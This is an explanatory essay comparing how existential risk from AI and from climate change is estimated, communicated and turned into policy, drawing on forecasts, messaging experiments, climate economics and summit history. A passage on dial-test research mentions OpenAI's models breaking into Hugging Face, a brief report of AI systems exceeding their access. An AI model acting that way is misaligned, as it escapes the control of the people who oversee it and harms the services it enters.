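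The projection of two billion assumes rapid population growth and a high-emissions scenario. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agree that researchers should study catastrophe, but call that emissions scenario implausible because it assumes a world that still relies heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy. They also dispute the claim that researchers have neglected catastrophe. The most extreme emissions scenarios, which they say researchers now widely consider implausible, account for about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent volumes on impacts.

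Burgess and colleagues propose warming of 2.1–3.5°C by 2100 as a more plausible high-end scenario. Studies of that range estimate economic damage at roughly 2–15% of world output. Even with slow economic growth, they write, income per person would more than double in most countries. They also warn that apocalyptic forecasts can do harm. Mistaken fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy. In an international survey of young people, 45% said that thoughts of climate change affected their daily lives, and 40% were hesitant to have children. The answers don't show how much of this distress comes from exaggeration and how much from accurate reports of severe harm.

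In their *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to emit as much as the highest scenarios assume, but argue that temperatures could still reach the levels those scenarios project if the planet responded more strongly than expected or emissions continued for longer. They add that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure attention to catastrophe. Both counts can be right, because a study can use an extreme emissions scenario but report only its effects in 2050, when warming is still moderate.

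They mainly object that their critics equate catastrophe with high warming. They think the outcome depends on five layers: emissions, the planet's response, the impacts, how fragile societies are and how people react. Any of these could go disastrously wrong. If each layer independently had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it in all five would be 0.99⁵, or about 95%, leaving about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

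The calculation shows how small risks add up, but the 99% is invented. With 99.9% for each layer, the total risk would be 0.5%. The calculation also assumes that a disaster in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe, but even very high emissions might not cause one if the planet responded weakly and societies adapted well. The 5% is therefore not an estimate of the real risk, and it refers to catastrophe rather than extinction.

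Both teams want research on catastrophic scenarios and neither calls extinction likely, so they are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. UNEP's estimate of 2.8°C is well within the range that Burgess's team considers plausible, but just below the 3°C that Kemp's team calls extreme. The reply to "Climate Endgame" is strongest on emissions but weaker on how societies would cope, because an average loss of income does not show whether some of them would collapse.

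### Toby Ord's two estimates

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made the best-known direct comparison of the two dangers in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and about 1 in 1,000 for climate change. He also gave 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 6 for all dangers combined. These figures also include catastrophes short of extinction.

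Ord explained his figure for AI in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. For climate change, he examined possible routes to a permanent end of civilisation, such as runaway warming and extreme heat, and found none that was likely. His figure of 1 in 1,000 largely reflects the possibility that scientists have missed something, such as a strong feedback. He described his figures as rough orders of magnitude, each of which could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his AI figure were three times too high and his climate figure three times too low, the risk from AI would still be about eleven times as high.

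Critics have challenged Ord's climate figure from both sides. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that it is too high for the evidence in Ord's book, which describes no convincing way for climate change to cause an existential catastrophe. The science writer Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), argues that Ord is too confident that climate change is not an existential threat. He says Ord disagrees with mainstream scientific opinion and fails to imagine how warming could interact with other dangers. But Becker's evidence for the mainstream view is weak, because he relies on a philosopher's book review and an article by Émile Torres, who chose which researchers to consult.

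Ord does discuss interactions, calling climate change a "risk factor" that could make other disasters more likely, for example by raising tension between great powers. But if warming led to a nuclear war that ended civilisation, he would count it under nuclear war. His 1 in 1,000 estimate therefore covers only the direct danger, and treating it as climate change's whole contribution understates the risk. Kemp and colleagues also object to the usual definition of existential risk, on which Ord's estimates depend. They call it "deeply ambiguous" because applying it requires agreement on what humanity's long-term potential is.

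The hundredfold gap depends mostly on the AI figure, which is the more disputed of the two. Neither the 50% nor the 20% behind it comes from a tested model. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study gave a median of 0.12% for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Anyone who accepted both that figure and Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change would consider the two dangers about equal. The comparison is therefore one careful person's judgement, and the IPCC has endorsed neither number.

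### Low probability and large harm

A 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction means about eight million expected deaths, by the calculation Gowers applied to AI. A 1% chance of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be just as bad by this measure, even if extinction were impossible.

The IPCC projects harm of a similar size. If the 250,000 extra deaths a year expected by 2050 continued until 2100, they would add up to 12.5 million. That total covers only four causes of death and leaves out floods, storms and wars. Someone concerned only with people alive this century could therefore rule out extinction from climate change and still have strong reasons to cut emissions.

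Ord gives extinction much more weight because it would also prevent every future generation from existing. People who share that view can rank a 1-in-10 risk from AI far above climate change, even though warming is already killing people. People who give more weight to well-established harm may rank climate change higher.

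## Experiments on how extinction and consensus messages affect people

Some critics think that warnings about a future AI catastrophe distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this idea with 10,800 people and found no consistent sign of distraction.

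### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They took real news headlines and opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about existential risk, five about present harms, five about AI's benefits, or none.

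They then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with reading no headlines.

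| Rating of present harms | Month | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
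| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and it is adjusted for the many hypotheses the team tested. If the headlines distracted people, the changes should be negative. Only one change is negative, and its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. That decrease did not recur in June, when each participant rated every statement instead of one random statement from each category. Whichever headlines they read, people still saw present harms as the more pressing risk.

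These results cover only the minutes after someone reads five headlines. Critics may have in mind slower effects, such as those of years of news coverage, or effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. Survey participants can rate every risk highly, but a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose among them. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was more cautious than her paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

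### Arguments for AI risk

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test from 2024. About 570 Americans took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, both before and after reading one of eleven arguments.

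AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the arguments that participants read. One closely resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. An eleventh argument, used as a control, had the same introduction presenting it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

The arguments had little effect. In the main round, 20% of participants raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with a mean answer of 24% and a median of 11%. In an earlier round, the organisers listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their probability while only 7 raised it. People who chose from a set of ranges also gave much lower answers than people who typed a number or moved a slider.

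Participants rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was among the three that did least to raise their probability estimates. One person rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Answers like these suggest that many participants had no settled estimate.

The argument from expert opinion, that experts give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction, did worst. One reader of the results suggested that participants had moved towards the number they were shown, which would usually mean lowering their estimates, since the median participant already said 11%. With only about 45 people per argument, the ranking could easily be due to chance. Still, this seems to be the only test of whether quoting the experts' 5% makes people more worried, and the results give no sign that it does.

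Arguments about people losing control of ordinary processes, for example through dangerous tools or the speed of change, raised probabilities most. Arguments about AI systems with their own aims ranked lower. This is another small difference between small groups, but if it is real, misalignment is one of the harder dangers to convince people of.

Longer exposure may have a larger effect. At the Harvard event mentioned earlier, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, answered a moderator's objections for 35 minutes and took audience questions for 13 minutes. Among the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after, the mean estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these people, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an average rise of 12 points among people who had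 heard only a little about the subject before. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

The event had no comparison group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour on another subject. People who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think he wants, even when they answer anonymously. Soares also co-wrote the paper about his own talk.

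### Extinction compared with jobs and children

A message can change someone's estimate of a risk without making them act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each.

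Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second lowest in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth. For jobs and children, describing the risk directly worked better than telling people that others agreed.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth produces large changes, and they find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. The 1983 television film *The Day After* looks like a counterexample, because it showed a nuclear war and affected public opinion. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. Their account is plausible, but the message test did not measure any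 of the three mechanisms.

Several of the team work for organisations that campaign on AI. The method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still have some effect. Participants also didn't have to act on the messages, for example by signing a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw a threat to them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The most popular theme might therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

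More recent work by Engagious, a messaging firm, suggests that campaigners do not have to choose a single theme. In July and August 2026, conservative and liberal focus groups used a dial to record their reactions to messages about AI risk. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), both sides responded well to a story that starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, and then turns to future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to measure an effect, and without a comparison group they can't show whether the order of topics mattered.

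### Telling people that climate scientists agree

Researchers have studied consensus messages far more thoroughly for climate change than for AI risk. Most of this work builds on the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015. In this model, a person who learns that nearly all climate scientists agree raises their own estimate of the agreement. This "gateway" belief makes them more convinced that climate change is real, human-caused and worrying, and then more willing to support action.

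*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest international test. On average, its 10,527 participants underestimated the agreement among scientists, which is 97%, by about 12 percentage points. About a third of them read a message giving the 97% figure, and another third read a control message. The table shows the difference between these two groups in Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference as a fraction of the usual spread in people's answers.

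| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Belief that it is a crisis | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 puts the average reader of the message above about 68% of the control group. An effect of 0.10 puts them above 54%, and an effect of 0.02 above 51%, close to the 50% expected if the message had no effect. The message corrected people's estimate of the agreement, changed their own beliefs slightly, and had no detectable direct effect on whether they wanted governments to act. Two earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments,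 found similar effects on estimates of agreement and on beliefs.

Defenders of the model reply that support for action is the last step and changes only indirectly. Većkalov and colleagues note that some studies, mostly American, found such indirect effects, and a few found direct ones. But experimenters can randomly assign who sees the message, not who revises their beliefs. People who revise their beliefs may be easier to persuade in general, so a statistical link between the later steps is weak evidence that one causes the next.

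Another objection is that participants are only repeating the 97% they have just read. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* tested this by assuming that every answer at or near 97% came from memory or a wish to please, and still found that the message reduced misperceptions. People who answered exactly 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than people who gave another number, the opposite of what we would expect if they were only repeating the figure.

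The message worked best on people who had not heard it before. It also had slightly more effect on the political right than on the left, probably because participants on the right started with lower estimates. The samples were not representative, however. More than two-thirds of participants had a university degree.

The remaining third of the participants read a longer message, which added that 88% of IPCC authors in a survey considered climate change a crisis. This made the message closer to a claim about danger than to one about causes. The addition did not increase worry, belief in a crisis or support for action. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that participants had little to learn from it, since their estimates of the figure were only about four percentage points too low. They also suggest that 88% may not be high enough, because even a small minority of dissenting scientists can make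 a message less convincing.

### What reported dissent does

Several experiments support that second explanation. In 2014 Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen reported a US survey experiment in which even modest disagreement among scientists reduced public support for environmental policy. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (2018) compared people who read that 97% of climate scientists agreed with people who read that 63% did, and with a control group. As the title indicates, people's own beliefs moved with the level of agreement they perceived.

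In 2017 van der Linden and colleagues tested how people respond to a consensus and a challenge to it. Some of their 2,167 American participants saw the 97% figure. Others saw a petition denying the danger of global warming, supposedly signed by more than 31,000 scientists, and others saw both. The figure alone raised estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points, and the petition alone lowered them by about 9. Estimates barely changed among people who saw both, although the separate effects add up to a gain of about 11 points.

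The team preserved nearly two-thirds of the original effect by giving people a detailed warning in advance, which explained that some of the petition's signatures were fake and that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science. This defence worked because the petition really was misleading, so a warning against dissenters who are genuine experts would need a different argument.

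Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood published an experiment in 2022 in which Americans read articles about climate change and answered questions in four waves. The last wave had 2,898 participants. Reading science coverage immediately made people's beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action. These gains faded over time, and opinion articles by sceptics could cancel them.

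### Frightening messages

"Fear Won't Do It", an influential 2009 paper by Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole, reports two small studies that asked people how different pictures and symbols of climate change affected them. Dramatic images caught people's attention and made the problem seem important, but they also tended to make people feel powerless. Images connected to everyday life and practical measures did more to make them feel able to act. The studies relied on people's descriptions of their own reactions, so they cannot measure how much a frightening message changes behaviour.

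Research on frightening messages in general has found more favourable results. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with a total of about 27,000 people, many from studies of health campaigns. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, larger than the effect of the 97% message on any outcome except people's estimates of scientific agreement. They worked better when they also described an effective action people could take, and the team found no conditions in which fear backfired.

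The biggest test for climate change, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), compared 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. It found that the messages' effects depended on what people were asked to do. One message was a "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of climate change. The control group read a passage from a work of literature.

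Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out certain numbers, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page they completed.

The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other message. But people who read it completed fewer pages of the tree-planting task than the control group. The message also reduced support for climate policies among people who started with low to moderate belief in climate change. Asking people to write a letter to a child who would read it in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, but it also reduced tree planting.

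Vlasceanu and colleagues consider several explanations for the drop in effort. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. After adjusting for time, five of the messages, including one about scientific consensus, increased tree planting, but some negative effects remained. A vivid account of a vast problem may also make planting a tree seem pointless, which would fit O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole's findings. Or messages of this kind may be better at changing opinions than at getting people to make an effort. Supporting policies or sharing information could also have made people less willing to plant trees, but participants who did either tended to plant more. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

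Information about personal responsibility does not guarantee action either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, another comparison of many messages, found that telling people their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although large environmental organisations promote tools that do this.

For AI, the closest equivalent is a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Johanna summarises the results in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. The 1,200 American participants read a frightening article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. All three articles said advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or misalignment, and the hopeful one stressed promising work to prevent it.

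The frightening article raised perceived risk most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were too small to rule out chance. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work.

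Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each emotion, so another difference between the texts could explain the results. Her results do agree with the larger body of research on one point, that belief in a workable solution matters as well as fear.

### Applying the climate results to AI

The 97% message works because most people underestimate how much climate scientists agree, and the true figure is high enough to impress them. No survey has found near-unanimous agreement that misaligned AI is likely to cause human extinction, so an honest message would have to report that experts are divided. The public may not be underestimating experts' concern about AI either, at least if the median of 11% in AI Impacts' test is representative.

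A campaigner could instead cite a view that most AI researchers accept. In Grace's survey, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, and in Field's, more than three-quarters thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Both figures are below the 88% that had no added effect in the 27-country test, though people may react differently to a figure they haven't heard before. A message that says "experts agree" would also be easy to undermine, because some prominent AI researchers, such as Yann LeCun, disagree. Van der Linden's team could discredit the climate petition by pointing out who had signed it, but that wouldn't work against critics with LeCun's expertise.

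No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond when told that AI experts disagree about extinction. The climate studies suggest that hearing about disagreement would reduce support for action, but in those studies disagreement implied that the problem might not exist. With AI, some people could take it as a sign that nobody is in control. The one known application of the gateway belief model to AI is *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), which reports two experiments on messages about scientific agreement on beneficial AI. The messages increased support for AI research indirectly, by making people more favourable and hopeful. These results suggest that consensus messages about AI can work where people believe there is a consensus, but they are not evidence that a warning would work.

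The findings on fear probably apply to AI better, because they do not depend on what experts think. Frightening stories about AI should spread easily, as Coxon's post did, but getting readers to do something difficult should be harder. Individuals can do even less about misaligned AI than about climate change, where they can at least insulate a house or fly less. Their options are mostly political, such as supporting a law or a pause. Johanna's results suggest that people are more willing to support regulation if they think it would work, and a message that presents extinction as almost inevitable gives them little reason to think it would.

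Even the successful messages had small effects, and the AI experiments measured them within minutes or, at Harvard, about an hour. None has a reported follow-up. In Nyhan's study, the effects of accurate climate coverage faded even though the science was settled, and people who read about AI will soon come across an expert who says the opposite. However, no experiment has reproduced years of repeated warnings from prominent scientists, which could change opinion in ways that one article or five headlines cannot.

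## How the framing of each risk has shaped public debate and policy

Governments sometimes act on a warning before scientists agree. When countries adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, the IPCC had not yet reported finding human influence in the temperature record. The countries accepted that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. People who want limits on AI likewise argue that a government can act on a serious risk without waiting for a consensus.

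### The expected loss from a small probability

The usual calculation multiplies the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 400 million lives, and much lower probabilities still give large losses:

| Probability of extinction from AI | Origin of the figure | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
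| 5% | Median in Grace's survey, if respondents had meant extinction alone | 400 million |
| 3% | Median of the experts in the 2022 tournament | 240 million |
| 0.38% | Median of the superforecasters in the same tournament | About 30 million |
| 0.01% | Invented for comparison | 800,000 |

Even the superforecasters' figure implies more expected deaths than the First World War caused. On this reasoning, experts can disagree widely about the probability and still agree that the risk deserves attention.

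The calculation gives the size of the danger, but a government also needs to know how far a policy would reduce it, and nobody has measured this for any AI policy. Suppose a policy costs $1 trillion. If it lowered the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the change that Gowers considered, it would save eight million lives in expectation at $125,000 each. US regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the policy would be well worth its cost. If it lowered the probability by only one in a hundred million, it would save 80 lives in expectation at $12.5 billion each.

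### Numbers without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI lack a sound basis. An insurer can justify an estimate of a driver's accident risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from the frequency of thousands of smaller ones because the physics is well understood. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics. AI forecasters can therefore offer only personal judgement, perhaps backed by a good record on other questions.

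Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good forecasting record would not show that someone's estimates of extinction risk are accurate. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. This barely affects her score. Showing that she is the worse forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. She could therefore put a one-in-a-million risk of extinction at 1%, ten thousand times too high, and still have an excellent record.

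People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her outlook techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose p(doom) was about a thousand times lower.

Their deeper concern is legitimacy. In a liberal democracy, they write, a government that restricts people's freedom must give reasons those people could accept, and a guess about extinction is not such a reason. They compare the expected-loss argument to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

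One reader commented beneath the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, and they have no better data for that claim than the forecasters have for theirs. The reader proposed that policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in a note by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That default is defensible, but the countries that adopted the 1992 climate treaty chose a different one.

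Another reader raised a problem for both sides. Climate scientists can describe what would happen if nobody tried to cut emissions and compare policies with that baseline. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A researcher who answers "5%" has already guessed how companies and governments will respond, so a government that bases its response on that 5% is partly reasoning in a circle.

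### Small chances of extreme warming

Climate economists had argued over the same problem fifteen years earlier. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that unlikely but extreme warming could matter more than everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. His argument concerns the "tail" of a probability distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes. If the tail is thin, as with people's heights, extremes become rare so quickly that economists can ignore them. If it is fat, their probability falls more slowly than exponentially, and the damage may grow faster than the probability shrinks.

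Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought climate change had a fat tail because people learn about probabilities from experience, and nobody has experienced the extremes. Under his "dismal theorem", the expected loss has no upper limit unless the economist imposes one, for example by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation. The estimate then depends heavily on that value. In one of his examples, a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended life would justify giving up about 83% of all consumption to avoid it.

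Weitzman also tried to estimate the chance of extreme warming. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would by itself cause about 1.2°C of warming. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour increase this to 1.2 ÷ (1 − *g*), where *g* is the strength of the feedbacks. He averaged 22 studies and put the chance of more than 7°C at about 5%, which corresponds to a *g* of 0.83. He then added 0.067 to *g* for carbon that warming would release from soils and other natural stores. This small addition raised the result from 7°C to 11.5°C, because the formula climbs steeply as *g* approaches 1. He rounded his results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C over about two centuries, and called them "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

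Later research has lowered the estimated probability of extreme warming. In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming. If the chance of exceeding 5°C is about 5%, the estimate from Weitzman's formula falls from 11.5°C to roughly 7°C, which would still be disastrous.

William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, accepted the mathematics but thought it applied only under special conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gave a simplified version with two numbers. α measures how steeply people's welfare falls as their consumption approaches zero, and *k* measures how quickly such outcomes become improbable, with a low *k* meaning a fat tail. The expected loss is finite if *k* + 2 is greater than α, so a fat tail alone does not make the loss infinite.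 For example, the loss is finite with *k* = 1.5 and α = 2.5, but infinite with *k* = 1 and α = 3.5.

Nordhaus also argued that Weitzman's assumptions lead to the absurd conclusion that people should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention costs too much. He added that a terrible outcome has no bearing on the choice of policy if no policy can prevent it. He looked at evidence from ancient climates and past economic disasters and concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun" that would make the theorem apply to climate change, though he thought economists should keep looking for one.

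Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this critique. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he conceded that his way of combining the studies might overstate the tail, and that the chance of more than 10°C of warming might be 2% instead of 5%, which he still found disturbing. He also noted that Nordhaus's own models used the same kind of welfare function that Nordhaus criticised for producing extreme results. He argued that if changing the function could change the recommended policy so much, the standard models were less reliable than they looked. Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor later made a similar complaint, reported by The Intercept, that such models are "inadequate to capture deep uncertainty and extreme risk".

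The asteroid example and Pascal's wager raise the same good objection to treating every imaginable disaster as decisive, but that objection does not justify treating an unknown probability as zero. Weitzman's main complaint was that his colleagues did this. He listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible disasters and thought climate change more worrying than any of them, though he called this little more than intuition. He judged risks by how much the evidence limits the probability of extreme outcomes. It limits that probability well for asteroids, since astronomers know their orbits and past collisions. By this test, AI looks much more like climate change than like asteroids, and probably worse than climate change, because climate economists at least had 22 studies to average.

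### Targets and emergencies

Governments set limits on warming without waiting for economists to agree. European Union environment ministers adopted a limit of 2°C in 1996, and nearly all countries accepted it at UN talks in 2010. Small island states campaigned for a lower limit with the slogan "1.5 to stay alive", because some of them could lose all their land. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries pledged to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Fear for the survival of particular countries therefore helped shape the treaty, and nobody had to claim that humanity would go extinct.

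People can easily mistake a climate target for a deadline to prevent catastrophe. In 2018 the IPCC calculated that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 to keep warming near 1.5°C. Newspapers reported that the world had 12 years to prevent a catastrophe. The following January, the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez spoke of the world ending in 12 years, which she later described as dry humour. The IPCC had described the emissions cuts that would meet a temperature target, and had not predicted a collapse in 2030.

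Over the same period, politicians began to declare a "climate emergency". Darebin, a council in Melbourne, did so in 2016, the British House of Commons and the European Parliament followed in 2019, and more than 2,000 governments and councils have now done the same. Most of these declarations have no legal force. Britain passed a law requiring net-zero emissions eight weeks after the Commons vote, but work on the policy had begun before the vote. Ministers had asked their official advisers about such a target in October 2018, and the advisers recommended it the day after the declaration. The declaration and the protests behind it may still have made the law easier to pass.

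Some leaders went further than the IPCC. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called climate change a "direct existential threat" in 2018. President Biden said in Hanoi in 2023 that warming above 1.5°C was the only existential threat more frightening than nuclear war. The IPCC had used similar words only about some islands and low-lying coasts.

### Bill Gates's memo

On 28 October 2025, shortly before the annual UN climate conference, Bill Gates published a memo that rejected this language. Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft who has invested heavily in clean technology, wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, especially in the poorest countries, but "will not lead to humanity's demise". He argued that a "doomsday outlook" had led people to focus too much on near-term emissions targets. He wanted governments to judge progress by human welfare more than by temperature,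 and to give more weight to health and farming in poor countries.

Gates's sentence about humanity is consistent with the IPCC's reports, and most replies addressed his conclusions. Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that developing countries faced no greater threat than the climate crisis and that Gates had it backwards. Kristie Ebi, who studies climate and health at the University of Washington, agreed that UN negotiators should concentrate on health and well-being, but thought he relied too much on clean technology spreading quickly. Some critics also called his argument a straw man, because few climate scientists predict extinction.

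After Bill Gates wrote in a memo that climate change would not end humanity, President Trump announced that he had "won the War on the Climate Change Hoax" and that Gates had admitted being wrong. Gates, who had called climate change a serious problem throughout the memo, said this misread him. The episode illustrates a danger of exaggerating a risk, because once the public associates it with the end of humanity, opponents can present any correction as an admission that the whole problem was invented.

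### From Bletchley to a proposed ban

Governments' first joint declaration on advanced AI avoided the word "extinction". In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also listed bias, privacy and misleading content among the issues to address. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, one reader graded the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not even allude to an AI takeover.

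The summit came five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted it, quoted the statement in a speech the week before the summit, but told people that this was not a risk to lose sleep over. The statement probably made the summit more ambitious, but his government had already begun to act on advanced AI when it announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, a month before the statement.

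Critics said the focus on future catastrophe pushed aside people AI was already harming. More than 100 trade unions, charities and experts told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity and had marginalised the workers and communities most affected. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, asked in London that week whether it was not "existential" for an elderly person to lose their health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

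Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among individual readers in their experiments, but they did not test institutions. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the government's attention, but the announcement emphasized crime and national security as much as loss of control. Talk of extinction did not stop the European Union from addressing present harms. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals largely with uses such as hiring, policing and credit scoring.

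The extinction framing also lost influence for a time. For the next large summit, in Paris in February 2025, the organisers replaced "Safety" in the title with "Action". Vice President JD Vance said there that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

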